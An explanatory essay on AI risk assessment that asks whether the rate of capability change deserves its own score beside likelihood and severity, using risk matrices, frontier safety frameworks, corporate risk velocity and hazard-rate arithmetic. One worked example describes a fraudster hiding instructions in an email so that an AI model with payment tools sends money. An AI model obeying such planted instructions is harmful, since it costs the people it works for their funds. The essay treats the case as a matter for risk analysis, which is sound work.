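# Rate of Capability Change as a Separate Dimension of AI Risk

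## Risk assessments and the date they are made

Risk assessment is the practice of working out which harms a product, activity or technology could cause and how much concern each one warrants. Hospitals, airlines, nuclear regulators and governments usually estimate how likely each harm is and how severe it would be. Since 2023, the companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have built their own versions of the practice. Their systems can change a good deal between assessments, so there is a case for estimating a third quantity, how fast a system's risks are changing.

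### Likelihood and severity

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes general guidelines on risk management as ISO 31000. The 2018 edition, *Risk management*, defines risk very broadly as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, so the definition covers an unexpectedly large harvest as well as a failed one.

People who work on safety tend to want a narrower definition of risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts ISO 31000 with ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety guide that defines risk as the probability and severity of harm to people. The paper gives Guide 51 priority for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) because the main aim there is to protect life. It also points out that most AI-specific risk standards predate such systems and deal with narrow, single-purpose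 ones.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has an AI framework, which is now under revision. *Framing Risk* (2023), the part of the framework that sets out its terms, defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the magnitude of its consequences. For harmful events, these are the same as likelihood and severity.

Many organisations combine likelihood and severity in a risk matrix, a grid with one along each side. The grid below comes from *Model matrix* (2026), a template that the National Patient Safety Agency (NPSA) drew up for British health trusts. An assessor describes the harm, scores its consequence from 1 to 5 by comparing it with written descriptions, and scores its likelihood from 1 to 5, using a measured frequency if there is one. The assessor then multiplies the two scores. A product of 1 to 3 is low risk, 4 to 6 moderate, 8 to 12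 high and 15 to 25 extreme.

| Consequence | Rare (1) | Unlikely (2) | Possible (3) | Likely (4) | Almost certain (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (5) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Major (4) | 4 | 8 | 12 | **16** | 20 |
| Moderate (3) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Minor (2) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Negligible (1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A fall from a hospital's unreliable patient hoist could leave someone with a long-term disability, which the template classes as major, a 4. Staff think a fall will probably happen at some point, but not repeatedly, so they rate it likely, also a 4. Multiplying the two gives 16, the cell in bold, which is an extreme risk. If the hospital repairs the hoist and the likelihood drops to 2, the score drops to 8. Multiplying ranks is crude, but it lets a manager sort a long list of unlike problems in an afternoon.

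A grid of likelihood against impact has no axis for time, but every likelihood score depends on the period it covers, because a flood is less likely within a week than within a decade. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), which plots the country's most serious risks on a 5 by 5 grid, states these periods. For non-malicious risks, it covers the next five years, and it gives a pandemic the top impact score and a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent over that period. For malicious risks such as cyber-attacks, it covers only two years, on the grounds that malicious threats can change much more quickly.

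The same likelihood can mean a different annual risk depending on the period it covers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the new register also gives a cyber-attack on data centres a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent. That puts it in the same column as the pandemic. But if the chance is the same every year, 5 to 25 per cent is roughly 1 to 6 per cent a year over five years, and roughly 2.5 to 13 per cent a year over two. The assessment therefore already reflects the speed of change through the length of the period, though the grid alone doesn't show this.

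### What a capability evaluation measures

AI developers' safety policies mostly deal with harms whose likelihood can't be estimated by counting past cases, such as a terrorist group using an AI model to build a biological weapon and kill thousands of people. Estimates of their likelihood rest largely on expert judgement, so developers measure a precursor to harm, the model's capabilities. A capability here means what a system can do when someone makes a serious effort to get it to, rather than what it usually does.

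A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something relevant to a particular harm. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, includes the biological tests that Anthropic ran on its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic measured how much the model helped novices, how well it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and how accurately it answered a public set of biology questions. These results are evidence about one factor in the probability of harm, not estimates of that probability.

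Measuring a model's true ability is difficult because developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. A model might fail every question on a weapons test by declining to answer, but a user who later found the right wording could still get the answers. Evaluators call the effort to bring out a model's full ability elicitation. They often begin by testing a version of the model that does not refuse.

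Fine-tuning, one way to make such a version, means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. This changes its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. Evaluators also fine-tune models to improve their performance on the task being tested, partly to find out what someone who stole the weights could achieve. Other methods don't change the weights. Tool access lets a model run code or search the web. Scaffolding is software around the model that can split a long job into steps, feed the result of each step back in, or set several copies to work together. The same weights can produce quite different results depending on the tools, the scaffolding, and how much computation the model may use for an answer.

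When eliciting a model's capabilities, OpenAI aims to approximate what a determined attacker could extract, using the best scaffolds available at the time, according to the policy that METR excerpts. Because scaffolds keep improving, OpenAI treats any one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Developers can also miss simpler methods. In an October 2024 review, included in its safety policy's history page, Anthropic (2026) noted that some evaluations had lacked best-of-N sampling (taking several answers and keeping the best) and chain-of-thought prompting (having the model reason step by step before it answers). Both were basic techniques by then. Anthropic judged that it was unlikely to have underestimated its models by much.

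An evaluation result describes a model as it was on the day it was tested, as measured by the best methods the evaluators then knew and had time to use.

### From test results to safeguards

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it looks for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to write one at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and by METR's count twelve had done so by December 2025. Their details vary a good deal. Nine of the twelve use capability thresholds, and eight include conditions for halting development.

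A developer usually begins with a threat model, a plausible path from its AI system to a severe harm. It then works out what the system would have to be able to do for that path to be possible, and records this as a capability threshold, a level of capability that calls for stronger safeguards. Evaluations show whether a new model is near that threshold. If it is, the developer tightens security to prevent theft of the weights and restricts what users can get from the model, for instance with filters and monitoring. If those safeguards are not ready, the developer holds the model back until they are. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body, describes this as an "if-then" structure and recommends it for risks that have not yet materialised, because the developer decides the trigger and the response in advance.

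Under OpenAI's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, for example, a model reaches "High" if it can help a novice with basic technical training create a known threat meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021 could. OpenAI must then put adequate safeguards in place before it deploys the model. The "Critical" level includes models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of models at this level, whether or not it plans to release them.

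Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and the required safeguards were in place. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version also included a commitment to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still matches capability thresholds with safeguards, but it separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped and others did not, the least careful would set the pace. GovAI traces California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act partly to company frameworks like this one.

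### Thresholds for capability and thresholds for risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm that an organisation will accept. In US aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For AI, the paper suggests setting a maximum increase, in percentage points, in the likelihood of criminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage.

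A capability threshold describes something a model can do, without specifying a probability or number of victims. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled, because harm is what society cares about and because a common unit such as expected deaths would let a company compare its cyber risks with its biological ones. But nobody can yet estimate AI risk reliably, and a company that wants to release a model has a strong incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues recommend that developers first decide how much risk is acceptable, then map the paths to harm to find the capability at which the risk would exceed that limit, and base their decisions mainly on the resulting capability threshold.

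Koessler and colleagues put compute thresholds one step further from harm. Compute here means the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU AI Act, for example, places heavier duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to risk, partly because a developer with better training methods gets more capability from the same number of operations. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use it only as a first filter. Effective compute corrects for better methods by counting an improvement in algorithms as if it were extra compute. In an example from Anthropic, a developer that triples its compute and makes its algorithms three times as efficient increases its effective compute ninefold.

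A risk assessment can become outdated even if the model hasn't changed, because risk depends not only on the model's capabilities but also on how many malicious people have access to it, how skilled and willing they are, and how well society has prepared. If a developer sets its cyber threshold on the assumption that few criminal groups know how to run AI agents, and a year later many do, the risk has gone up even though the same model is still below the threshold.

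### One date, months of use

A system's risk profile is the set of harms it could cause in a given deployment at a given time, with the likelihood and severity of each. A snapshot assessment describes that profile on one date, and people rely on it until the next assessment.

Anthropic's current policy is unusually explicit about the date its risk assessments describe. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report about its models as of a stated "coverage date", which may be up to 30 days before publication. Someone who reads a report just before the next one appears could be reading about the situation seven months earlier. Anthropic adds a separate analysis between reports when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, or finds that an internal one poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. These analyses cover changes from one model to another, but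 they are less useful when the circumstances around an already deployed model are changing.

Within seven months, the developer may fine-tune the model again or let customers do so. Outside programmers may write better scaffolds and connect the model to tools that did not exist during the evaluation, and users learn from each other what it can do. NIST warns in general terms that some latent risks may increase as AI systems adapt and evolve. Google DeepMind reassesses a new version of a model if it performs materially better, because its risk profile may have changed.

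*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from a method used in nuclear and aerospace engineering, which adds up the failure rates of components to get a failure rate for the whole system. The paper argues that modern AI has no such components, and that fine-tuning, new releases or, in advanced cases, the AI itself can rewrite the decision rules, so the chance of failure varies with time. It compares assessing such a system to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

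One response is to assess risks more often. BCI's *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025) reports that officials began updating individual risks in the British register in 2025 as often as new evidence required. Each score is then replaced sooner, but it still includes only likelihood and severity.

Two AI systems could both score 12 on the matrix today, with likelihood rated possible and severity rated major. One might have scored 12 for three years, while the other scored 4 in the spring and 8 in the summer, and its developer is about to give it new tools. A manager who sees only the matrix would give them the same safeguards and the same date for the next review. Should assessors score the speed of change separately, or would a careful estimate of likelihood and severity already include it?

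## Five different things called the speed of a risk

Whether speed deserves its own score depends on what the assessor means by speed. A corporate risk manager who calls a risk fast usually means the damage would come soon after something went wrong. An AI researcher is more likely to mean models are improving quickly, and a regulator may mean a company is struggling to keep up. People use the word for at least five quantities, which have different units and describe different things.

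| Quantity | What it measures | Typical unit | What it belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of onset | Time from a triggering event to its full impact | Seconds, days or months | One type of harm |
| Rate of change of the risk profile | Change in the likelihood or severity of harms over time | Percentage points of annual probability, per month | One system in one deployment |
| Rate of capability change | Movement in a stated measure of capability over time | Test points per month, or doublings per year | One system, one developer's series of models, or the whole field |
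| Acceleration | Change in a rate | Test points per month, per month, or the new rate divided by the old | Usually a developer's series or the field |
| Rate relative to response time | How much of the remaining margin disappears before safeguards are ready | None, because it is a ratio | A system together with the organisation responsible for it |

### What each quantity measures

Speed of onset is the length of time between a starting event and the harm, and a shorter time counts as a higher speed. If ransomware locks a hospital's records ten minutes after an intruder gets in, the speed of onset is ten minutes. The assessor has to specify the starting event. A biological attack might make thousands of people ill within two weeks of a pathogen's release, but a year or more after the attackers first asked an AI model for help. One model can contribute to several harms, each with its own speed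 of onset.

The rate at which a risk profile changes is how fast its risks rise or fall before anything has gone wrong. Suppose assessors put the chance that an AI system will leak customer data at 2 per cent a year in January and 5 per cent a year in April. The annual probability has risen by one percentage point a month. Over the same three months, the chance of fraud might have fallen because the company fixed a bug, so one risk in a profile can rise while another falls. To get a single rate for the whole profile, the assessors would need a common unit, such as expected financial loss.

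A rate of capability change should specify what is being measured and whether the rate describes a model, a developer or the whole field. Suppose one developer's best model solves 40 per cent of the tasks on a hacking test in January and its successor solves 60 per cent in July, while a rival's best model goes from 60 to 70 per cent. The trailing developer has gained 20 points in six months, but the field, measured by its best model, has gained 10. The trailing developer's January model may still be in use, and its own rate is zero if nobody has given it new tools or better scaffolding. A customer who relies on that model learns little about it from hearing that AI is improving quickly.

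Acceleration is a change in the rate, and whether progress is accelerating can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose the longest job AI agents can usually finish would take a person one hour in January, two hours in July and four hours the next January. Progress has accelerated if measured in hours, because the agents gained one hour in the first half-year and two in the next, but it has been steady if measured in doublings, at one every half-year. An assessor needs at least three measurements to detect acceleration, and considerably more if the results are noisy. This matters because Anthropic uses a form of acceleration as a danger threshold.

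To compare a rate with a response time, an assessor needs to know the distance to the capability threshold. Suppose a developer's best model is 30 points below the threshold, and each month the developer's models gain 5 points. At that rate, they will reach the threshold in six months. If the developer needs three months to detect the change, decide what to do and put safeguards in place, the safeguards will be ready in time, but if it needs nine months, they will be three months late. In general, safeguards will be late if the ratio *rT/d* is above 1, where *r* is the rate, *T* is the response time and *d* is the distance to the threshold. The ratio is 0.5 for a developer that needs three months and 1.5 for one that needs nine. A developer can reduce the ratio without changing its models, for instance by building the safeguards in advance.

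For speed of onset, the relevant comparison is instead with the time an organisation needs to contain an emergency that has already begun. Shutting down a misbehaving agent might take minutes, while designing and testing a new safeguard might take months. A company can be very good at either task and still be bad at the other.

### Trends, jumps and fluctuations

A rate is most informative when change is steady. On 1 January, three hypothetical AI systems each have a 2 per cent annual chance of causing a serious data leak, and by 31 December each has an 8 per cent chance. For the first system, the figure rises by half a percentage point every month as more staff begin to use it. For the second, it stays at 2 per cent until November, then rises to 8 per cent in one afternoon when the owner connects the system to the customer database. For the third, it goes up and down between 1 and 9 per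 cent all year, depending on what users paste into the system.

Two annual snapshots would give the same average rate for all three systems, half a point a month. For the steadily rising system, that rate is a reasonable basis for forecasting when the risk will become unacceptable. For the system connected to the database, the average is nearly useless. Its risk rose six points in one afternoon, and neither the yearly rate nor that afternoon's rate helps predict the next jump. Its owner would do better to list the changes that could cause a jump and reassess the risk before making any of them. The fluctuating system has no trend to extrapolate, so its owner needs to know the range and leave enough margin for the days when the risk is high.

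Unintended changes in a deployed model, known as drift, can take any of these forms.

### Risk velocity in corporate risk management

Scoring the speed of a risk comes largely from corporate risk management, where it is usually called risk velocity and usually means speed of onset. Osundahunsi (2012), in *Effective project risk management using the concept of risk velocity*, draws on 2007 research by the consultancy Deloitte. In Deloitte's survey, 70 per cent of finance executives agreed that velocity was a core consideration, but only 11 per cent had introduced it into their risk assessments. Deloitte gave the example of two risks with the same high probability and impact, one 18 months away and the other two months away, and gave priority to the nearer one. Osundahunsi turned the idea into a formula, dividing a risk's score by the number of days to impact.

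Deloitte staff also wrote the idea into guidance for the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a body sponsored by five accounting, finance and auditing associations. *Risk Assessment in Practice* (Curtis and Carey, 2012) argues that likelihood and impact leave out how fast a risk could arise and how fast a company could respond. It adds ratings for vulnerability, meaning how poorly prepared the company is, and for speed of onset. On its illustrative scale for speed of onset, a risk that strikes with little or no warning scores 5, one that takes days to a few weeks scores 4, a few months 3, several months 2, and a year or more 1. The scale measures the time until the company first feels the effects, which can be long before the full impact.

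In their worked example, a company rates 60 risks and plots them on a grid of impact and likelihood. Supply chain disruption scores 4.8 for impact and 3.7 for likelihood. New substitutes for the company's products score 4.5 and 3.6, so the two dots are almost on top of each other. But the disruption scores 4 for speed of onset and the substitutes score 1, which the company shows by drawing one dot larger than the other. Speed doesn't affect where the dots go, though managers may use it afterwards to adjust the ranking.

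Curtis and Carey discuss other kinds of speed but do not give them their own scales. They distinguish dynamic risks, such as some market risks, which need continual monitoring, from more static ones, which a company can reassess periodically unless an alert prompts an earlier review. They also suggest that a company might consider the rate of change in its industry when it rates its own vulnerability. A company that followed the paper closely would therefore consider how its risks change, but its speed rating would still measure how soon an event would hurt it.

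Later guidance mostly treated velocity as optional. Deloitte's slide deck *Practical Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (2012) lists speed of onset, impact and vulnerability as the criteria for rating risks. NC State's *Survey of Risk Assessment Practices* (2015) includes velocity among the dimensions an organisation can choose to rate, alongside others such as persistence and preparedness. *Applying enterprise risk management to environmental, social and governance-related risks* (2018), by COSO and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, treats likelihood and impact as the usual criteria and velocity as one a company may add. It reports that velocity often comes up when executives meet to compare and vote on risks.

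Georgetown University's *Impact, Likelihood and Velocity* rates velocity as high if the university would feel the impact less than three months after the event, medium if it would take three to nine months, and low if it would take longer. A separate row covers reaction time, the time available to plan a response before the serious consequences. The two measures can give different ratings. If a change in visa rules would reduce enrolment after six months, its time to impact is medium. But if the university needs a year to recruit students from elsewhere, it has no useful time to react, which would suggest a high rating.

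Practitioners also disagree about when to start measuring. Protecht's *Risk Velocity*, an article from a risk management company, compares a radio presenter attacking a firm on air with customers gradually changing their habits. Both are unlikely and catastrophic, so they share a cell on the grid, but the broadcast would do its damage almost at once. Protecht separates the time from now until the cause occurs from the time between the cause and the impact. Deloitte's 18 months and two months run from today until the impact, so they combine the two. A company could have years before an event that would then ruin it in an hour, and a reader who sees only the word "velocity" can't tell which interval the assessor measured.

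Some definitions are looser still. In *The Velocity of Risk*, Ramamoorti, Wanserski and Stover (2019) define velocity as the "speed or ferocity" with which events occur, which mixes severity with speed. They want internal auditors to make velocity a key metric, but support this with anecdotes, such as a restaurant chain whose shares fell by 44 per cent within 90 days of a food-poisoning outbreak. WBCSD's advice on environmental risks lists velocity and speed of onset separately, although Curtis and Carey use the terms interchangeably.

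There is very little research behind any of this. Parkin reviewed the literature in *What has time to do with risk?* (2021), a short paper in the *New Zealand Journal of Employment Relations*, and found a handful of practitioner articles, one master's thesis, a very short mention in a COSO report, and a few articles that applied the term "risk velocity" to share markets and banking. Parkin, then a master's student, called the paper a preliminary communication and questioned whether risk velocity was more than the assessor's qualitative judgement. Another literature review, *Missing Aspects of the Risk*, concluded that academic work had not yet addressed the speed and duration of risks, and illustrated its own suggestions with an imaginary case. To validate the ratings, researchers would have to find out whether different assessors give the same risk the same velocity and whether companies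 that use the ratings handle crises any better.

Parkin divides velocity into time to cause, time to impact and time to recover. The examples show why the distinction might be useful, even without much evidence for the scores. New Zealand's Whakaari volcano might stay quiet for a long time, but a tour group on the island when it erupts has no time to react. The shift from video rental to streaming was slow throughout. One New Zealand rental chain shrank from more than 100 shops to seven, but it had years to anticipate the decline. Rating the two risks on time to impact clearly separates them, but it doesn't show whether either danger was greater this year than last.

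### Scoring how fast the risk itself changes

Shrivastav (2026) does try to score this in *The three-tier illusion*, a blog post for Kellton, a company that sells technology services. The post starts from the common practice of sorting AI systems into three risk tiers at deployment. Assistive tools with access to harmless data are low risk, systems that partly automate decisions are medium, and autonomous systems that handle sensitive data are high. Shrivastav argues that companies then leave the labels alone while they add tools, data and users. The post proposes measuring "risk velocity", meaning how fast a system moves between tiers compared with the organisation's capacity to notice and respond. This is a rate relative to response time, but risk managers already use the same name for speed of onset.

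The definition is sensible, but the accompanying calculator doesn't implement it. It multiplies a rating for how fast a system is gaining autonomy by a rating for how sensitive its data is, then divides by a rating for the organisation's maturity in managing AI. Only the autonomy rating measures change. In an organisation with a maturity of 1, a system that is barely gaining autonomy (rated 1) but handles very sensitive data (4) gets a velocity of 4. A system that is gaining autonomy much faster (3) but handles harmless data (1) gets a velocity of only 3. Curtis and Carey had warned years earlier that such ratings are labels and shouldn't be used in calculations.

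Three tiers are also a coarse measure of risk. A system already in the high tier could get access to a company's bank accounts, and then to its building controls, without changing tier. Its velocity would be zero by definition, even though its risk kept rising.

Shrivastav reports having reviewed AI governance frameworks at dozens of organisations, but provides no data on how many systems changed tier, how long they took, or whether the calculator would have predicted the change. Shrivastav also claims without evidence that fixing a system once it is visibly high-risk costs about ten times as much as fixing it earlier. The post is a vendor's proposal and doesn't show that the score works. Its more practical advice, which doesn't depend on the score, is that companies review each system's tier every quarter, and sooner if they add a tool, update the model, have a serious incident or see usage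 exceed ten times its original level.

The premise that an AI system's risk changes after deployment has better support than the formula, for instance from Wisakanto and colleagues. The nearest equivalent from an established risk management body is COSO's recent guidance for companies in general. *From Guidance to Action* (Luttenton, Samp and Stone, 2026) objects that multiplying likelihood by impact approximates the expected loss, roughly the average over many repetitions, while many of a board's decisions depend on extreme outcomes and on how quickly conditions could shift. It recommends comparing risks by the range of possible outcomes, how quickly conditions could shift and the disruption to the company's objectives.

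This is much closer to the rate of change of a risk profile than to speed of onset, a notable change from COSO's 2012 paper. Luttenton and colleagues suggest that a company write down a base case and a bad case for an important decision, rather than add another rating from 1 to 5. The company would also note what would widen the gap between the two cases and choose two triggers for revisiting the assessment. Someone has to watch each trigger, preferably using data the company already collects, such as incident trends or supplier performance. The paper draws on a survey and interviews with risk managers, so it is evidence of what practitioners find useful, but it doesn't test whether the method prevents losses.

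### Four test cases

Four invented cases show how much depends on the choice of quantity.

Suppose a developer's models go from recognising 50 per cent of bird species in photographs to 90 per cent in six months. The rate of capability change is high, nearly 7 points a month, but the risk profile has barely changed. A policy that demanded stronger safeguards after any rapid improvement would waste the developer's time here. The developer should still find out why the models improved. Extra training on birds would be little cause for concern, but if the models have become better at recognising small visual differences in general, they may also have become better at identifying people in surveillance footage, which could lead to harm.

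In the next example, a small company uses a model to draft replies that an employee reads and sends. On Tuesday the company lets the same model send email and pay invoices by itself. The model's weights haven't changed, and neither the developer's series nor the field has advanced. But a fraudster who hides instructions in an incoming message might now get the model to make a payment, so the risk profile has jumped. Speed of onset has changed too, because money can now leave the account in seconds, without an employee acting first.

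Whether the *capability* has changed depends on what counts as the system. The model with its new tools can do things that the model alone could not, so a test of the whole system would show a jump. But if the developer had tested the model with email and payment tools before release, its measured capability would be unchanged, and only the risk in this deployment would have risen. Months of steady results would have given no warning of Tuesday's change, but a rule requiring the company to reassess before adding a tool would have caught it.

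An unchanged model can also become more dangerous without any decision by its developer or owner. Suppose a model can write code that exploits a flaw in a new scheduling program for hospitals. Five hospitals use the program when the developer tests the model, and 500 use it a year later. The model's score on the hacking test is the same and its rate of capability change is zero, but the potential severity has risen as more hospitals became exposed. The useful indicator is the number of hospitals using the program, which no evaluation of the model would include. If the program's maker then fixed the flaw and the hospitals installed the update, the risk would fall quickly, again with no change in capability.

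Finally, an electricity company uses an AI system that can open and close switches on the grid. The system's abilities, its permissions and the grid itself have hardly changed in three years. One wrong command could black out a city in seconds. This risk would score 5 for speed of onset on Curtis and Carey's scale, but the rate of change of its risk profile is close to zero. Weekly tests would mostly produce the same result. The company would get more protection from limits on what the system can switch and from automatic cut-offs, since no human operator could react in time.

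A risk can also have a slow onset while the capability behind it changes quickly. A developer's models might be improving every month at helping novices make a biological weapon, although an attacker would still need a year to build one. An assessor who scored only speed of onset, measured from the attacker's first request for help, would give this risk a 1 and might put off the next evaluation, which would be a mistake because the models are improving so quickly.

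## Whether rate adds anything to likelihood and severity

### The case for a separate dimension

A company acts on a risk score until the next review, and the risk can rise in the meantime. Two systems with the same score, like the two that scored 12, can be changing at different rates. The company needs to know the rate to choose safeguards and a review date, so the assessment should include it.

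The rate of change matters more the longer people rely on a score. An organisation that rescored its systems every morning could act on that day's figure. But if its safeguards took three months to build, it would still need some warning, because safeguards started on the day the score became unacceptable would be ready three months too late.

The rate also has to be informative. As with the three systems that could leak data, it helps forecast a steady rise but not a sudden jump. It needs a direction too, because a scale that runs only from slow to fast would give the same rating to a system quickly becoming safer and one quickly becoming more dangerous.

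The same argument could justify adding many other dimensions. Likelihood and severity also leave out whether a harm is reversible, who suffers it, and how confident the assessor is, all of which a manager might want to know. An assessment with a dimension for every useful fact would be unusable. The case for adding rate is stronger than most, because rate affects how long the likelihood and severity scores stay accurate.

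### The redundancy objection

An actuary might reply that rate belongs in the likelihood score and doesn't need its own. Likelihood always applies to some period, and if an assessor estimates it properly for the whole period until the next review, the estimate already allows for any rise during that time.

The mathematics uses a hazard rate, *h*(*t*), which is the chance of the harm per unit of time at time *t*. Let *S*(*t*) be the loss if the harm happens then. To find the expected loss, the assessor divides the period into short intervals, multiplies the chance of harm in each interval by the loss it would cause, and adds up the results. As the intervals get shorter, the sum becomes an integral:

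Expected loss from time 0 to time *T* = ∫₀ᵀ *h*(*t*) *S*(*t*) d*t*

Suppose systems A and B each have a hazard rate of 1 per cent a year on 1 January, and a failure of either would cost $10 million. A's rate stays the same, while B's doubles every three months and reaches 16 per cent a year by the end of December. A snapshot in January would give the two systems the same score, but their expected losses soon diverge.

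| Period | Expected loss, A | Expected loss, B |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $25,000 | $36,000 |
| April to June | $25,000 | $72,000 |
| July to September | $25,000 | $144,000 |
| October to December | $25,000 | $289,000 |
| Whole year | $100,000 | $541,000 |

B's hazard rate doubles four times a year, so after *t* years it is 0.01 × 2⁴ᵗ. The integral over one year is 0.01 × (2⁴ − 1) ÷ (4 ln 2), or about 0.054, and multiplying by $10 million gives $541,000. These totals allow for more than one failure. If each system can fail only once, they are slightly lower, at about $99,500 and $527,000.

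An assessor with this forecast would judge B more than five times as risky as A for the year, without scoring the rate of change. Over the first three months, B's expected loss is about 1.4 times A's, so the rate matters less if the next review is soon.

The objection therefore holds when the assessor has a good forecast for the full period and uses it. The UK's National Risk Register does something similar when it gives the likelihood of a cyber-attack over two years. The objection fails when the assessor relies on a snapshot. Applying January's 1 per cent to the whole year, for example, would put B's expected loss at $100,000, which is $441,000 too low.

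AI developers' capability evaluations are even further from a forecast, because they contain no hazard rate, current or future. Koessler and colleagues warned that nobody can yet estimate AI risk reliably, and estimating how it will change over the coming year is harder still. The actuary is right about an ideal assessment, but developers don't have one.

Even an ideal assessment requires someone to estimate the rate. The $541,000 figure assumes that B's hazard doubles every three months, and it is very sensitive to that assumption. B's expected loss for the year would be about $216,000 with a doubling time of six months and about $1.5 million with a doubling time of two months. An assessor who considers these two equally likely should expect a loss of about $866,000, well above $541,000, even though B's four doublings a year are halfway between two and six. Because growth compounds, underestimating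 the rate causes a larger error in the expected loss than overestimating it by the same number of doublings. An assessor who recorded only the final likelihood would leave out the rate estimate, which is the assumption that matters most.

Multiplying separate scores can also understate a rising risk. Suppose B's potential loss grows steadily from $10 million to $20 million over the year as more customers come to depend on the system. The integral gives an expected loss of about $894,000. If one assessor estimates the year's likelihood at 5.4 per cent, another estimates the average severity at $14.4 million, and a manager multiplies the two, the result is only about $781,000. The product is too low because a failure is most expensive when it is most likely. Coarse scales hide more of a rise. One column of the National Risk Register's grid runs from 5 to 25 per cent, so a risk could become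 almost five times as likely without changing column.

### Counting the same rise twice

If the likelihood score already includes the forecast rise, a separate score for speed counts the rise twice. Suppose a third system, C, has a constant hazard rate of 5.4 per cent a year and the same potential loss of $10 million, so its expected loss for the year equals B's. If the company adds a point to B's score for speed, B will rank above C despite the equal expected loss.

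But there are good reasons to treat B and C differently. At the end of December, B's hazard rate is 16 per cent a year and C's is still 5.4 per cent, so B is much more dangerous for the following year. A safeguard installed on 1 July that halves the hazard from then on would also avoid more expected loss from B by the end of the year, about $216,000 compared with $135,000 from C. The annual total doesn't show either difference, but the forecast used to calculate it does.

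Assessors can easily avoid double counting by labelling each likelihood as either a snapshot or a forecast for a stated period. Readers have to adjust a snapshot for the rate of change. With a forecast, the rate shouldn't add to the score, but readers can use it to see when the risk will be highest and what to expect afterwards.

Speed of onset can also cause double counting, because it can change the probability that an organisation avoids the loss. Parkin writes that velocity "is not a discussion of probability", which is right about the event itself, since a hurricane isn't more or less likely because it arrives quickly.

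SouthState Correspondent, a division of a US bank that serves other banks, gave an example in 2022. When the first credit shocks hit in September 2007, banks had less than 45 days to sell their construction and land loans before everyone knew the whole sector was in trouble, but selling a loan portfolio takes about 60 days. By November, construction loans were trading at a 30 per cent discount, which later reached 70 per cent. Banks commonly list loan sales as a safeguard against such a shock, so they record a low residual risk (the risk left after safeguards).

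SouthState Correspondent suggests a formula that subtracts from a risk's likelihood only the probability of preventing the loss in the time available. Suppose a credit shock has a 30 per cent chance of occurring, and a bank expects to sell its loans in time in two cases out of three. Its residual probability of a loss is 10 per cent, or 30 per cent if the sale would take too long to help. Likelihood now accounts for the speed of onset, so an extra velocity score would count it twice. The original score was wrong rather than incomplete, but asking how fast the shock would arrive would have exposed the mistake.

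For many other risks, knowing the speed of onset makes little practical difference. Parkin describes a busy port where, without controls, a vehicle would hit a pedestrian within days or weeks, causing an almost instantaneous injury. The likelihood and severity are already high enough to justify separating people from vehicles, whether or not anyone rates the speed. A rating for speed of onset is mainly useful when the organisation relies on a response it can start only after the event has begun, such as selling loans or shutting down an AI agent.

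### Less time to adapt

In the example of A and B, the rate is a clue to how large a risk will be later, but it could also cause harm itself. The same AI capabilities might do more damage if they arrive quickly, because people have had less time to prepare. Two identical models could then pose different risks on the same date, depending on how quickly the field reached that level, and an evaluation of the model alone would not measure that difference.

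*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. One of its examples is spear phishing, in which criminals use AI to write fraudulent emails tailored to particular employees. A company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, train them to recognise the emails, and put misleading documents on its servers so that a successful thief gains less. These measures don't change the AI model, but they take time because someone has to identify the threat, choose a response, put it in place and check that it works.

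Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely understood. They warn that AI could create problems faster than society can implement solutions, which would be especially bad if a harm became permanent after going unchecked even briefly. For example, a major disruption to the labour market might lead to social instability that would be harder to deal with than the first stages of automation.

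The time defenders have depends partly on how quickly a capability spreads. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Toner (2025) argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a capability that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years.

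Toner calls the time lag between the most advanced models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They could help power companies secure their networks, for instance, or screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment.

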